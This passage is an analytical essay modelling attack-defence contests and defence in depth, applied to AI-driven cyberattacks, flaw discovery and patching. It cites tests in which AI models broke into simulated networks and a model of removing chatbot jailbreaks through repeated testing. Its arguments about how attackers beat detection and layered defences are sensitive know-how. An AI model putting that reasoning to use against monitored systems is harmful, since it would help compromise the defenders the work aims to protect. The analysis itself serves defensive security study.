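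The attacker's task can be harder in real conflicts than the formulas suggest, because they assume that it can move its force freely between fronts. Tanks, for example, can't blockade a harbour. In *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026) study a side that must win against every type of attack, using several kinds of resource that are each more effective against some types than others. They find upper and lower bounds on its chance of success, and prove that these are equal when there are two types of attack.

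Their formulas also apply to an attacker who must win both on land and at sea against a defender with one unit of force in each place. An attacker with four units that can fight in either place has even odds. If three of the units can fight only on land and one only at sea, its chance is 37.5%. With forces in that fixed proportion, it needs 5.3 units in total for even odds, a third more than if its forces were flexible.

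This matters for the assumption that greater intelligence raises effective force by a single multiplier. Under the every-front rule, an attacker's overall chance of winning can't be higher than its chance on its worst front. Suppose an attacker has a thousand times the defender's force on nine fronts but only matches it on the tenth. If it can't move force to the tenth front, it has at best even odds overall. Under the one-front rule, the same attacker would strike where it was strongest.

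Attacks on many fronts usually also need many people, and the rule for winning affects how well they cooperate. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a group of attackers as strong as its best member against a group of defenders as strong as its weakest. In equilibrium, one attacker does all the work, even when some of the others value success more. *The Attack and Defense Games* (Sheremeta, 2019) discusses the hypothesis that attackers have more reason than defenders to rely on others' efforts, because defenders share a common fate if they lose. When the attack must succeed on every front, attackers share a fate too. A team that holds back on its own front makes the whole attack fail, so it gains little by leaving the work to others, but a single incompetent team also makes the attack fail.

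### Networks with several paths

Many systems mix the two rules. An army can keep fighting as long as one supply road is open, so an enemy has to cut every road, but it can cut each one at any point. Paarporn and Marden call this network path defence, and their example has three paths from a source to a destination, with four points along each.

If the paths share no points, each one is a group of four fronts where the attacker needs only one success, so it counts as a quarter of a front. The three paths together count as three quarters of a front, so the attacker needs 0.75 times the defender's force for even odds and 3.75 times for a 90% chance. If the attacker could cut each path at only one point, those figures would be 3 and 15.

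More generally, k separate paths with m vulnerable points on each count as k/m fronts. Adding paths helps the defender and making them longer helps the attacker, so a second road helps the defender less if it is twice as long as the first than if it is the same length. The defender's best strategy is to pick one path at random and protect every point on it. The attacker strikes one point on each path.

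If all the roads cross the same bridge, the attacker can cut them all by taking that bridge. The attacker then needs no more than the ratio needed to win on a single front, however many roads there are.

Kovenock and Roberson give the example of a system with five parts, all of which the defender has to hold. Three of the parts contain two targets each and fail if the attacker takes either one. The other two contain five targets each and fail only if the attacker takes all five. The system counts as 6.4 targets for the defender, because each of the six targets in the first three parts counts as one and each of the other two parts counts as a fifth of a target. The attacker needs 0.16 times the defender's force for even odds. If the last two parts had only one target each, the system would count as eight targets and the attacker would need 0.125 times the defender's force.

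Eight spare components thus raise the required ratio by only a quarter, because the attacker mostly strikes the parts without spares. When the attacker has better than even odds, it strikes each part with spares about 3% of the time and each part without them 31% of the time. Adding spares to the six targets that lack them would help the defender much more. If every target had four spares, the system would count as 1.6 targets and the attacker would need 0.63 times the defender's force.

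### What players do in the laboratory

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested the one-front rule on 96 students at Purdue University. In each round, two players secretly divided tokens among four boxes and lost whatever they spent. The attacker won by taking any box, while the defender had to hold all four. Winning was worth 200 tokens to the defender and 40 or 80 to the attacker, depending on the round. Half the sessions used lottery contests and the rest used all-pay contests. The students played 20 rounds with each prize, switched roles after ten, and faced a random opponent each round. They earned about $25 on average, including a $20 participation fee.

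Under all-pay rules, attackers behaved much as the theory predicts, striking at most one box in 89% of rounds with the smaller prize and 81% with the larger one. Under lottery rules, the theory predicts that they will spread their tokens evenly over all four boxes. But Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010), in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, report that attackers struck exactly one box almost 45% of the time and all four only 28% of the time. In the 2018 version, attackers struck at most one box, including rounds in which they attacked nothing, in 54% and 51% of rounds for the two prize sizes.

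Defenders were closer to the theory under both rules. With lottery contests and the larger prize for the attacker, they covered every box in 84% of rounds, against a predicted 83%, and none in 12%, against a predicted 17%. In the matching all-pay rounds, they covered every box 62% of the time, almost exactly as predicted, and none 30% of the time instead of 37.5%. But under lottery rules they varied the number of tokens widely, when the theory predicts the same amount on every box each time.

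The experimenters think attackers concentrated under lottery rules because they needed only one success and so naturally put everything into one attempt. This explanation also casts some doubt on the all-pay result. If players attack a single box under either set of rules, then doing so under all-pay rules, where theory recommends it, is weak evidence that they worked out the equilibrium.

It is unclear how much the mistake reduced attackers' earnings. When the experimenters excluded rounds with extreme spending, attackers who struck one box would have earned an average of 3.8 tokens with the smaller prize against randomly chosen defenders from the same sessions, compared with 6.7 for those who struck all four. With the larger prize, the averages were 23.4 and 29.5. But when the experimenters included those rounds, the two strategies earned nearly the same.

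These results also bear on the every-front rule. The instructions spoke only of participants and boxes, so nobody was told that they were attacking or defending. The player who needed all four boxes was in the same position as an attacker who has to win on four fronts. The average spending in each version of the game therefore gives a rough test of the every-front formulas:

| Contest | Opponent's prize | Spending of the player who needed all four, relative to opponent | Win rate from the formula | Actual win rate |
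|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 40 | 4.4 | 44% | 49% |
| Lottery | 80 | 2.5 | 26% | 32% |
| All-pay | 40 | 5.5 | 64% | 67% |
| All-pay | 80 | 2.1 | 26% | 32% |

The player who needed every box won 3 to 6 percentage points more often than the formulas predict, so the formulas slightly overstate the ratio this player requires. They are still close enough to suggest that needing every front does carry a penalty, and that it is about as large as the formulas predict. The test covers only four fronts and win rates between about 30% and 70%, so it provides no direct evidence about a 90% chance of winning on ten fronts, where the formulas' predictions differ most.

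Spending departed from the theory more than win rates did. Under lottery rules, both sides spent between 21% and 47% more than predicted. In their survey *Experimental Research on Contests*, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) describe overspending as one of the two regular findings in such experiments, along with spending that varies more than predicted. The explanations they list include mistakes, impulsiveness and the pleasure of winning. If both sides overspend in similar proportions, the required ratio changes very little, because the ratio form depends only on relative force. But it means real opponents may keep fighting when the equilibrium predicts they would give up.

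The habit of concentrating could matter more, because under the every-front rule the defender is the side that needs only one success. If defenders in a lottery contest put everything on one randomly chosen front out of ten, the attacker needs 10 times their force for even odds instead of 14, and 90 times for a 90% chance instead of 94. Concentrating therefore hurts the defender most when the odds are fairly even.

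In all these games, the attacker commits its forces to every front at once. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025) describe an experiment by Cary Deck and Sheremeta in which the contests came one after another and the defender had to win them all. In both theory and the laboratory, defenders stopped fighting when they did not value the prize enough.

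## Layers of defence that must be passed one after another

Security engineers use the term "defence in depth" for a series of obstacles that an attacker must pass one after another. A burglar who faces a fence, then an alarm, then a safe has to beat all three, as under the every-front rule. But a burglar who fails at the safe can often come back another night, and may by then know how to get past the fence. How well defence in depth works depends mostly on what happens between attempts.

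Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models computer networks that face huge numbers of AI-run attacks. The simplest version is a blockade of n layers. Each layer fails to stop an attempt with probability p, independently of the others, so one attempt gets through all of them with probability p^n. The chance L that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

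L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. The first group includes the argument that attackers need only one success, and the second includes the argument that they must penetrate every defence. Both are true in this formula, because an attempt must beat every layer to succeed, but only one attempt has to succeed.

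Taking logarithms gives ln(1 − L) = N ln(1 − p^n). For small x, ln(1 − x) is close to −x, so when L and p^n are both small

N ≈ L / p^n

Each extra layer multiplies the number of attempts the attacker needs by 1/p, where p is the chance that an attempt gets past a layer. In Lohn's example p is 0.43, so each layer is weak and multiplies the attempts needed by about 2.3. Ten such layers still keep the risk of a breach at about 0.1% against five attempts, and 25 layers give the same protection against a million. The attacker needs about 3,200 attempts for an even chance of breaching ten layers, and about 10,700 for a 90% chance.

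These numbers also give a required ratio. If each layer is a lottery contest between the forces that meet there, then p = A / (A + D), and p = 0.43 describes an attacker with about three quarters of the defender's force. Against ten layers, the attacker needs the following ratio at each layer:

| Independent attempts | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 94 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
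| 1,000 | 0.93 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

An attacker with a single attempt needs the same ratios as for ten simultaneous fronts. With a thousand attempts, an attacker weaker than the defender at every layer has even odds of success. An attacker moving from layer to layer can also use its whole force at each one. If it loses none of that force along the way and the defender divides its own evenly over the ten layers, the required ratio of the attacker's force to the defender's total is only a tenth as large.

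The attempts have to be different from one another, however. Lohn points out that worms and botnets already attack on an enormous scale, but a defence that stops one copy usually stops them all, so a million copies count as little more than one attempt. AI might make the attempts original enough to be independent.

### Layers that buy time

Some defences only have to hold until someone notices the attack. In Lohn's delay model, an attacker takes time τ to get through each layer, and the defender detects attacks at a rate λ. The attacker gets through one layer unnoticed with probability e^(−λτ) and through all n layers with probability e^(−nλτ). The product λτ is the time needed to break a layer divided by the average time the defender needs to detect an attack. When the two times are equal, the attacker gets through a layer unnoticed 37% of the time.

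If both sides become twice as fast, λ doubles and τ halves, so λτ stays the same. The attacker can make twice as many attempts a year, but when λτ is 1, adding one layer more than offsets this. If both sides become a million times faster, 14 extra layers are enough.

A change in relative speed matters far more because it affects every layer. With 20 layers and λτ = 1, about two attempts in a billion succeed. If only the attacker becomes twice as fast, each attempt is 22,000 times as likely to succeed, and the defender needs 40 layers to bring the chance back to its original level.

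It is unclear which side AI will speed up more. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). But the agency's head, Richard Horne, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix software flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Lohn adds that defenders can slow attackers, for instance by locking accounts or requiring human approval for risky actions, and that attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

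### Attackers that learn

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) uses the example of a safe to show how much partial progress can help. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500, because the burglar can solve one dial at a time.

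Lohn's learning attacker works in the same way. Once it has broken a layer, that layer stays open to it. It fails (1 − p)/p times on average before breaking each layer, so its average number of failures is

n(1 − p) / p

For p = 0.43 and n = 10, an attacker that learns fails about 13 times on average, whereas one that doesn't learn needs 3,200 attempts for even odds of success. With 20 layers, the learning attacker averages 27 failures, and the non-learning attacker needs 15 million attempts for even odds. Each extra layer therefore multiplies the number of attempts needed by an attacker that starts afresh each time, but only adds to the number needed by one that learns.

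Lohn calls this quantity the number of attempts, but it counts only failures. The average number of attempts including successes is n/p, or about 23. Layers of unequal strength take longer to break than equal ones with the same average p. Two layers that both have p = 0.02 take 98 failures on average to break, while a pair with p = 0.01 and p = 0.03 takes 131.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models that learn in roughly this way. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into a hardened, simulated company network in every completed run, while an older model failed every time. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and combined what they learned across systems. The faster model took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run. If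 failed attempts cost the same, 3,200 of them would cost about $540,000.

The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. In the learning model, an attacker that nobody interrupts eventually gets through any layer it can break, and more layers only delay it. The all-or-nothing results fit this model better than one of independent attempts with a fixed chance of success.

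### Detection and repair

Each failure also gives the defender a chance to notice the attacker. If the defender detects a failed try with probability d, Lohn puts the chance that an attacker breaks every layer undetected at

(1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p)

Once the defender detects an attacker, it repairs all the layers, and the attacker has to start again. In Lohn's main example, there are 100,000 attackers and 15 layers, each layer takes an average of 20 tries to get through, and the defender detects 5% of tries. The formula gives a risk of under 5% that any attacker succeeds.

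That figure is far too low, because the formula gives every attacker the average number of failures. Some attackers are lucky and break layers quickly, which leaves the defender few chances to notice them, and among 100,000 attackers the luckiest ones decide the outcome. To allow for luck, consider a single layer. On each try the attacker breaks it with probability p, fails and alerts the defender with probability (1 − p)d, or fails unnoticed and tries again. The chance that it breaks the layer before the defender detects it is

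p / (p + (1 − p)d)

In the example, an attack has a 51% chance of getting through each layer and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through all 15, instead of the 1 in 2.2 million that Lohn's formula gives. This raises the risk of at least one breach to about 99%. The defender needs 22 layers to reduce that risk to 4%.

Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after the correction. Each layer still roughly halves an attacker's chance, so adding one layer offsets roughly a doubling in the number of attackers. But the three ways of improving the defence are equivalent only in Lohn's approximation. Starting from 15 layers, doubling their number cuts the risk to 0.02%, while doubling the detection rate or the average number of tries per layer cuts it only to about 1%.

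When p and d are small, the attacker's chance of getting through each layer is close to p / (p + d). This is a lottery contest in which the attacker's force is p, its chance of breaking the layer, and the defender's force is d, its chance of noticing.

### What the protection depends on

The defender's advantage depends most on repairing broken layers. With full repair, a single attacker would need about 22,000 campaigns on average to get through the 15 layers. If the defender only threw the attacker out and left the broken layers open, the attacker would get in after about 285 failures, having been caught about 14 times.

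*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), which set AI attackers against AI defenders on simulated networks, gives an example of detection without adequate repair. On one company network, a small defending model detected the attacker ten times as fast as a larger model, but it failed to replace login credentials and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 computers, the same as with no defender. When the larger model defended, the attacker took 45% fewer computers and advanced at a third of the speed.

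Without a defender, attackers achieved between 41% and 100% of their goals, depending on the network. The most effective defences cut this to between 0% and 55%, but guarding a single computer on a network of 30 made almost no difference. When defenders covered every computer on that network, they kept the attacker out, but their firewall rules made every server unreachable, presumably for the company's staff too. Lohn likewise warns that many layers may be impractical if each one gets in the way of work.

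Lohn also assumes that attackers don't tell each other which layers they have broken, since defenders might be listening. That is plausible for rival criminals, but one operator running 100,000 copies of an AI system doesn't have that worry. If the copies share each success immediately and all try the same layer in each round, thousands of them break it in the first round, and 15 rounds are enough for 15 layers. The defender is certain to notice, so the outcome depends on whether it can finish its repairs before the last round.

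*Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) presents an earlier model in which all attackers add to a common stock of broken layers while the defender finds and repairs them. If a repair takes ten times as long as a break, one attacker keeps about ten layers broken, and ten attackers keep about a hundred. With this sharing, the number of layers the defender needs grows in proportion to the number of attackers, whereas in the 2026 model it grows by about one each time the number of attackers doubles. However, the 2026 model leaves out the benefit to the defender when a repair made because of one attacker also shuts out others who had found the same weakness.

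A flaw shared by several layers also undermines the calculation. The 2019 paper multiplies the chance that all n layers fail by f^(n−1), where f is above 1 if layers tend to fail together. If p, the chance that a single layer fails, is 0.43 and f is 1.5, each layer after the first fails 64.5% of the time once the ones before it have failed. An attacker then needs 83 independent attempts, instead of 3,200, for an even chance of getting through ten layers.

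The tests included such flaws. On the undefended network of 30 computers, one default password gave the attacker full control of ten web servers and then of the ten employee computers behind them. Zorz reports that in the AISI test, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers.

If one flaw opens every layer, adding more layers with the same flaw doesn't help. Suppose each of 100,000 attackers independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding such a flaw. The risk of a breach is then at least 63%, however many layers there are. A defender whose ordinary layers are strong should therefore worry most about what those layers share, such as passwords, suppliers and administrators.

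### More attempts or better ones

Greater intelligence could help an attacker make more attempts, break layers more often, learn more from failure or hide better. These have very different effects. The table starts from the case with 22 layers, in which 100,000 attackers have a 5% chance of breaking a layer on each try and the defender detects 5% of failures:

| Change in the attackers | Risk of at least one breach | Equivalent increase in the number of attackers |
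|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | None |
| Twice as many | 8% | 2-fold |
| Never repeat a failed method | 99.7% | 140-fold |
| Half as likely to be noticed | Over 99.9% | 460-fold |
| Twice as likely to break a layer on each try | Over 99.9% | 680-fold |

The third row assumes that each layer has 20 equally plausible weaknesses, only one of which is real. An attacker that remembers its failures finds the real one in about half as many tries as one that doesn't. Remembering failures, hiding better and breaking layers more easily all help the attacker at every layer, so their gains multiply, while the gain from doubling the attacker's numbers applies only once.

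An earlier AISI test also shows how strongly success in a long chain of steps depends on the chance of completing each one. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, the Anthropic model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack in three out of ten tries. If the steps were independent and equally hard, this would imply about a 96% chance of completing each one. Increasing that chance to 99% would raise the chance of completing the whole chain from 30% to 72%.

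So far, AI seems to have helped real attackers mainly by making attempts cheaper and more numerous. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 but says none of the weaknesses they exploit are new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The models in the latest AISI test, however, devised new techniques. If real attackers gain that ability, the number of attacks will be a poor measure of how much more dangerous those attackers have become.

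The edge an attacker needs also depends on how many others are trying. A single attacker with one campaign against 22 layers has even odds of getting through only if, on each try, it is about 31 times as likely to break the layer as to be noticed. For a 90% chance, it must be about 210 times as likely. With 100,000 independent attackers, a ratio of 1.4 gives even odds that at least one gets through, and a ratio of 1.6 gives a 90% chance.

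## How the defender's advantage changes as both sides grow

The ratio form assumes that an attacker needs the same ratio of forces at every scale, but Garfinkel and Dafoe dispute this. In their models of invasions and software attacks, growth on both sides first helps the attacker, who can strike wherever the defense is thin. Later it helps the defender, who eventually covers every place where an attack could succeed, a point called saturation. This matters for AI because a better tool often raises the effective force of both sides at once.

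### Armies on a border

The invasion model has N points along a border where the attacker might strike. At most M units of force can usefully fight at one point, since crowded troops get in each other's way and make an easy target for artillery. Each unit of defenders at a point destroys b units of attackers, so b is the local defender multiplier. Any attackers left over break through. No reinforcements arrive during the battle. The defender can't tell where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, and the attacker does best by sending M units to as many points as it can.

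Each point then holds D/N defenders and lets M − bD/N attackers through. An attacker with force A can do this at A/M points, so the total that breaks through is

S = A(1 − bD / (NM))

This holds if A is a whole multiple of M, up to NM, and D is no more than NM/b. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example has ten points, a maximum of one unit at each, and b = 2:

| Defender's force | Force that breaks through if the attacker's is equal | Required ratio to get one unit through |
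|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 4.5 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0 | No ratio is enough |

Each defender is worth two attackers. With two units on each side, the attacker can send a full unit to each of two points, where it meets only 0.2 defenders and loses little. With five units on each side, every point has 0.5 defenders, enough to destroy the one unit that the attacker can send there. A larger attacking army doesn't help, because the extra units have no room to fight. Between these sizes, an attacker weaker than the defender can still get a unit through.

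The defender reaches saturation at NM/b, so strong positions bring it sooner. With b = 3, the defender needs 3.3 units instead of 5.

The idea predates the model. In 1960 the military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued that a defender needs a certain number of troops for each mile of front, and that an attacker can easily find weak points if the defender has fewer. Biddle and colleagues found the same rise and fall in 1991 using a model with several dozen parameters.

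Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the early phase with the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along part of its eastern border. The line didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's 1940 plan depended on that gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better with twice the resources on both sides.

Their other case is the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies used a long disinformation campaign to make the German army guard many possible landing sites, then concentrated their attack on five beaches. They still suffered several times as many casualties as the defenders, and on Sword Beach they were already running out of room. Germany could have defended every plausible site more easily if both sides had had much larger forces. If both forces had been much smaller, the Allies might not have landed enough troops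 to achieve anything inland.

These cases show that the parts of the mechanism exist, but they can't test the prediction, because we can't observe how 1940 would have gone with twice the money. France might also have spent the extra money on something other than extending the Maginot Line.

### Flaws in software

The software model concerns zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A program has N flaws. The attacker's effort A and the defender's effort D are the numbers of flaws each can expect to find, and the two sides search independently. The defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker's expected number of usable flaws is then

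E[S] = min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender missed. While neither side has found everything, this is A(1 − D/N), the invasion formula with b and M both equal to 1. For a program with ten flaws:

| Effort by each side | Expected usable flaws | Chance of at least one | Required ratio for one expected flaw |
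|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% | 0.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | No ratio is enough |

The expected number peaks when each side finds half of the flaws. The third column, which Garfinkel and Dafoe don't calculate, assumes that each side finds a number of flaws exactly equal to its effort. It is much less encouraging for a defender whose attacker needs only one flaw, because that attacker is almost certain to succeed until the defender has found nearly all of them.

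In a large program, the late phase can start very late. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws and the defender repairs 99% of them. An attacker that finds only 228 flaws at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 100 that remain, so its required ratio is 0.02. Many attacks need more than one flaw, which helps the defender somewhat. The Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility used four zero days. But if an attack needs one usable flaw in each of four programs, and both sides have found nine of the ten flaws in each program, the attack still succeeds 66% of the time.

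The defender's advantage depends heavily on whether the two sides search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the defender gains if both sides tend to find the same flaws. If both use the same tool, and it finds the same flaws in the same order, an attacker with equal effort never finds anything the defender has missed. Human searchers seem to find mostly different flaws. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover a flaw that a defender has found, and a 2017 RAND study supports this, though not conclusively. AI tools may be more alike than people are, in which case automation would help defenders even before saturation.

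### When to expect the pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce early growth in the attacker's success and a later decline:

- Full coverage of any one place makes an attack there fail.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every place.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to cover at least one place much better than the defender does.
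- The attack as a whole succeeds to some degree if it succeeds anywhere, and fails if it fails everywhere.

The last condition rules out the every-front rule, because a single breakthrough achieves nothing under that rule. The third condition is not met by a fortress with only one gate, because the attacker has no gap to look for.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. In a standard model, the defender shares its interceptors equally among the incoming missiles, each interceptor hits with probability p, and each missile that survives hits the target with probability q. The expected number of hits is

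qA(1 − p)^(D/A)

If D/A stays fixed, the expected hits grow in proportion to A. With p = 0.5 and q = 1, a ship that accepts one expected hit needs 24 interceptors against 8 missiles, but 384 against 64. The attacker therefore needs one missile for every six interceptors in the larger fight, compared with one for every three in the smaller. To reach saturation, the ship would have to fill the air around it with interceptors, which would probably collide with or destroy one another. Defensive drones might do better, because each can hover, coordinate with the others and attack several targets in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider saturation by drones plausible but far from certain.

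All these models have a single round, with no second wave of attackers and no time for the defender to recover. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the pattern to hold in longer conflicts but haven't examined this in depth.

### AI and the search for flaws

Automated flaw-finding had become routine by 2026, though in 2019 Garfinkel and Dafoe could still treat it as mostly a matter for the future. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month, Anthropic and these partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model.

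These are a developer's figures for its own product, but outside checks support them fairly well. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real and 62% as high or critical.

The Firefox result suggests that defenders were still far from saturation in early 2026. If earlier searches had found nearly all the flaws, a better AI model would have had few left to find. The overlap between two searches would measure saturation directly. Suppose a second search finds 200 flaws, 50 of which the first search had also found. If the searches are independent, as the contest model assumes, the first search found about a quarter of all the flaws. Two runs of similar AI models would overlap more than independent searches do, so this method would make defenders look closer to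 saturation than they are.

Anthropic wanted defenders to have the AI model before attackers had anything similar, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join the project. In the software model, suppose each side's effort is 2 in a program with ten flaws, and early access to a new tool raises the defender's effort to 8. The attacker's expected number of usable flaws falls from 1.6 to 0.4. Once the same tool raises the attacker's effort to 8, the number returns to 1.6. Early access therefore gives lasting protection only if the defender uses the time to get close to saturation.

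Repairing flaws has been slower than finding them. By late May, Anthropic had reported about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Patches took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The count is low partly because the reports were recent, and some patches may have gone unannounced. Companies that repair their own code move faster. In three weeks, users of an Anthropic security tool patched over 2,100 flaws with a weaker, publicly available model. In the software model, D should therefore measure flaws repaired and A should measure flaws found, so a tool that speeds up finding but not repairing raises A more than D.

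There is less evidence about how much attackers have gained. In July 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that figure, along with the view of a researcher at the security company VulnCheck that AI was helping research more than exploitation. Even 1% could be many flaws if discoveries multiply, and the figure excludes any flaws that attackers have found and kept secret. In September, Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The flaws that AI finds are also more likely to let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's computer, according to *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026).

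Attackers may not need to wait for a flaw to become public. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, before the public patch was available. This is one person's experience, but it threatens the usual open-source practice of keeping a flaw secret among a small group while maintainers prepare a patch.

In October, some operators in Europe and elsewhere took their websites offline because of flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, according to EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders’ Patch Window* (2026). Going offline keeps intruders out, but it also achieves the aim of an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the service. The last of the four conditions fails for that attacker, who gains without breaking in anywhere.

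### Patches that nobody installs

A patch protects only computers where it is installed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. It cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the previous year.

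The software model can include such an organisation. Suppose it installs only half of the patches that the defender produces. Attackers might have to find the remaining flaws themselves, or they might learn about them from the published patches. With ten flaws and equal effort, the expected number of usable flaws is:

| Effort by each side | All patches installed | Half installed, attackers search for flaws | Half installed, attackers study patches too |
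|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If attackers have to find flaws on their own, an organisation that installs half of its patches or fewer never reaches the phase in which growth helps it. If attackers can study the patches, and the organisation installs half of them, other defenders' searches make it less safe against an attacker that would find fewer than half of the flaws alone, and safer against one that would find more. Once defenders have found all ten flaws, even an attacker that does no searching can use the five that the organisation has not patched.

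The WannaCry attack of 2017 followed this pattern. Microsoft had released a patch about two months earlier, but the attack still hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. A company that installed patches within two weeks would have been safe. The same company would be exposed for up to two weeks to an attacker that can build an exploit on the day a patch appears.

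In the same year, the credit agency Equifax patched most of its systems within days of a warning but overlooked one old web application. Attackers used it to steal records on about 148 million Americans, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and an accurate inventory of the company's systems. Being better at finding flaws wouldn't have helped, because this one was already public and had a patch.

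*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that most trailing-edge organisations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. If so, their good record is due to a small A rather than a large D, and cheap AI labour could end it without any new kind of attack. The paper predicts that these organisations will spend more on security, but mostly after an attack has damaged them.

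### Defences that wear out

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, a repaired flaw stays repaired. In Bono's model, the attacker's investment in AI, a, also erodes the defences. If the attacker has even odds before either side invests in AI, and d is the defender's investment, the attacker's odds afterwards are

P / (1 − P) = attack strength / (1 + defence effectiveness × d)

The result of equal growth depends on how fast the erosion happens. To illustrate, let attack strength be √(1 + a). The effectiveness of defence either stays at 1 or falls as 1 / (1 + a), a type of erosion that Bono also uses:

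| Investment by each side | Attacker's chance without erosion | Attacker's chance with erosion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 41% | 49% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% |
| 8 | 25% | 61% |
| 99 | 9% | 83% |

With erosion, growth helps the defender very slightly at first and then helps the attacker. This is the reverse of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern. The numbers depend on the chosen curves, and nobody has yet measured erosion well enough to say which column is more accurate.

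Erosion probably matters most for defences that try to recognise an attack, such as spam filters and intrusion detectors, because an attacker can learn what these defences detect and avoid it. It matters much less for a correctly repaired flaw. In Bono's view, defenders could reduce the erosion by attacking their own systems with AI and fixing what they find, but they couldn't end it because, unlike attackers, they have to keep everything running while they make changes.

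Growth can also give a defender more to watch. Bono assumes that a fixed capacity for handling security alerts has to cover every attack surface, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. If a company has ten surfaces and treats the alerts from each separately, its first unit of defensive investment has, relative to the attacker's, a tenth of the effect it would have with one surface. This disadvantage disappears if alerts from each surface fully inform detection on all the others. If an alert is a tenth as useful on other surfaces as on the one it came from, the disadvantage falls from tenfold to about fivefold.

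Companies could also share alerts, but each would bear the cost while others received most of the benefit. Bono therefore expects them to share too little, though this part of the argument is informal. Sharing could help companies detect what an attacker does after arriving through a trusted supplier, though it wouldn't prevent the initial attack.

### New flaws and old ones

Saturation requires a limited number of flaws. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* states the conditions precisely for attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that make a chatbot ignore its rules. Suppose that N attacks work at the start, the defender finds each remaining one with probability at least ε in every round of testing, every repair works, and later changes never undo it. The chance that any attack still works after t rounds is then at most

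N(1 − ε)^t

This falls to zero, so the defender eventually stops every attack. For N = 1,000 and ε = 5%, 231 rounds are enough for a 99% chance that the defender has stopped them all. A thousand times as many attacks would take only 369 rounds, because each round reaches every remaining attack with the same probability.

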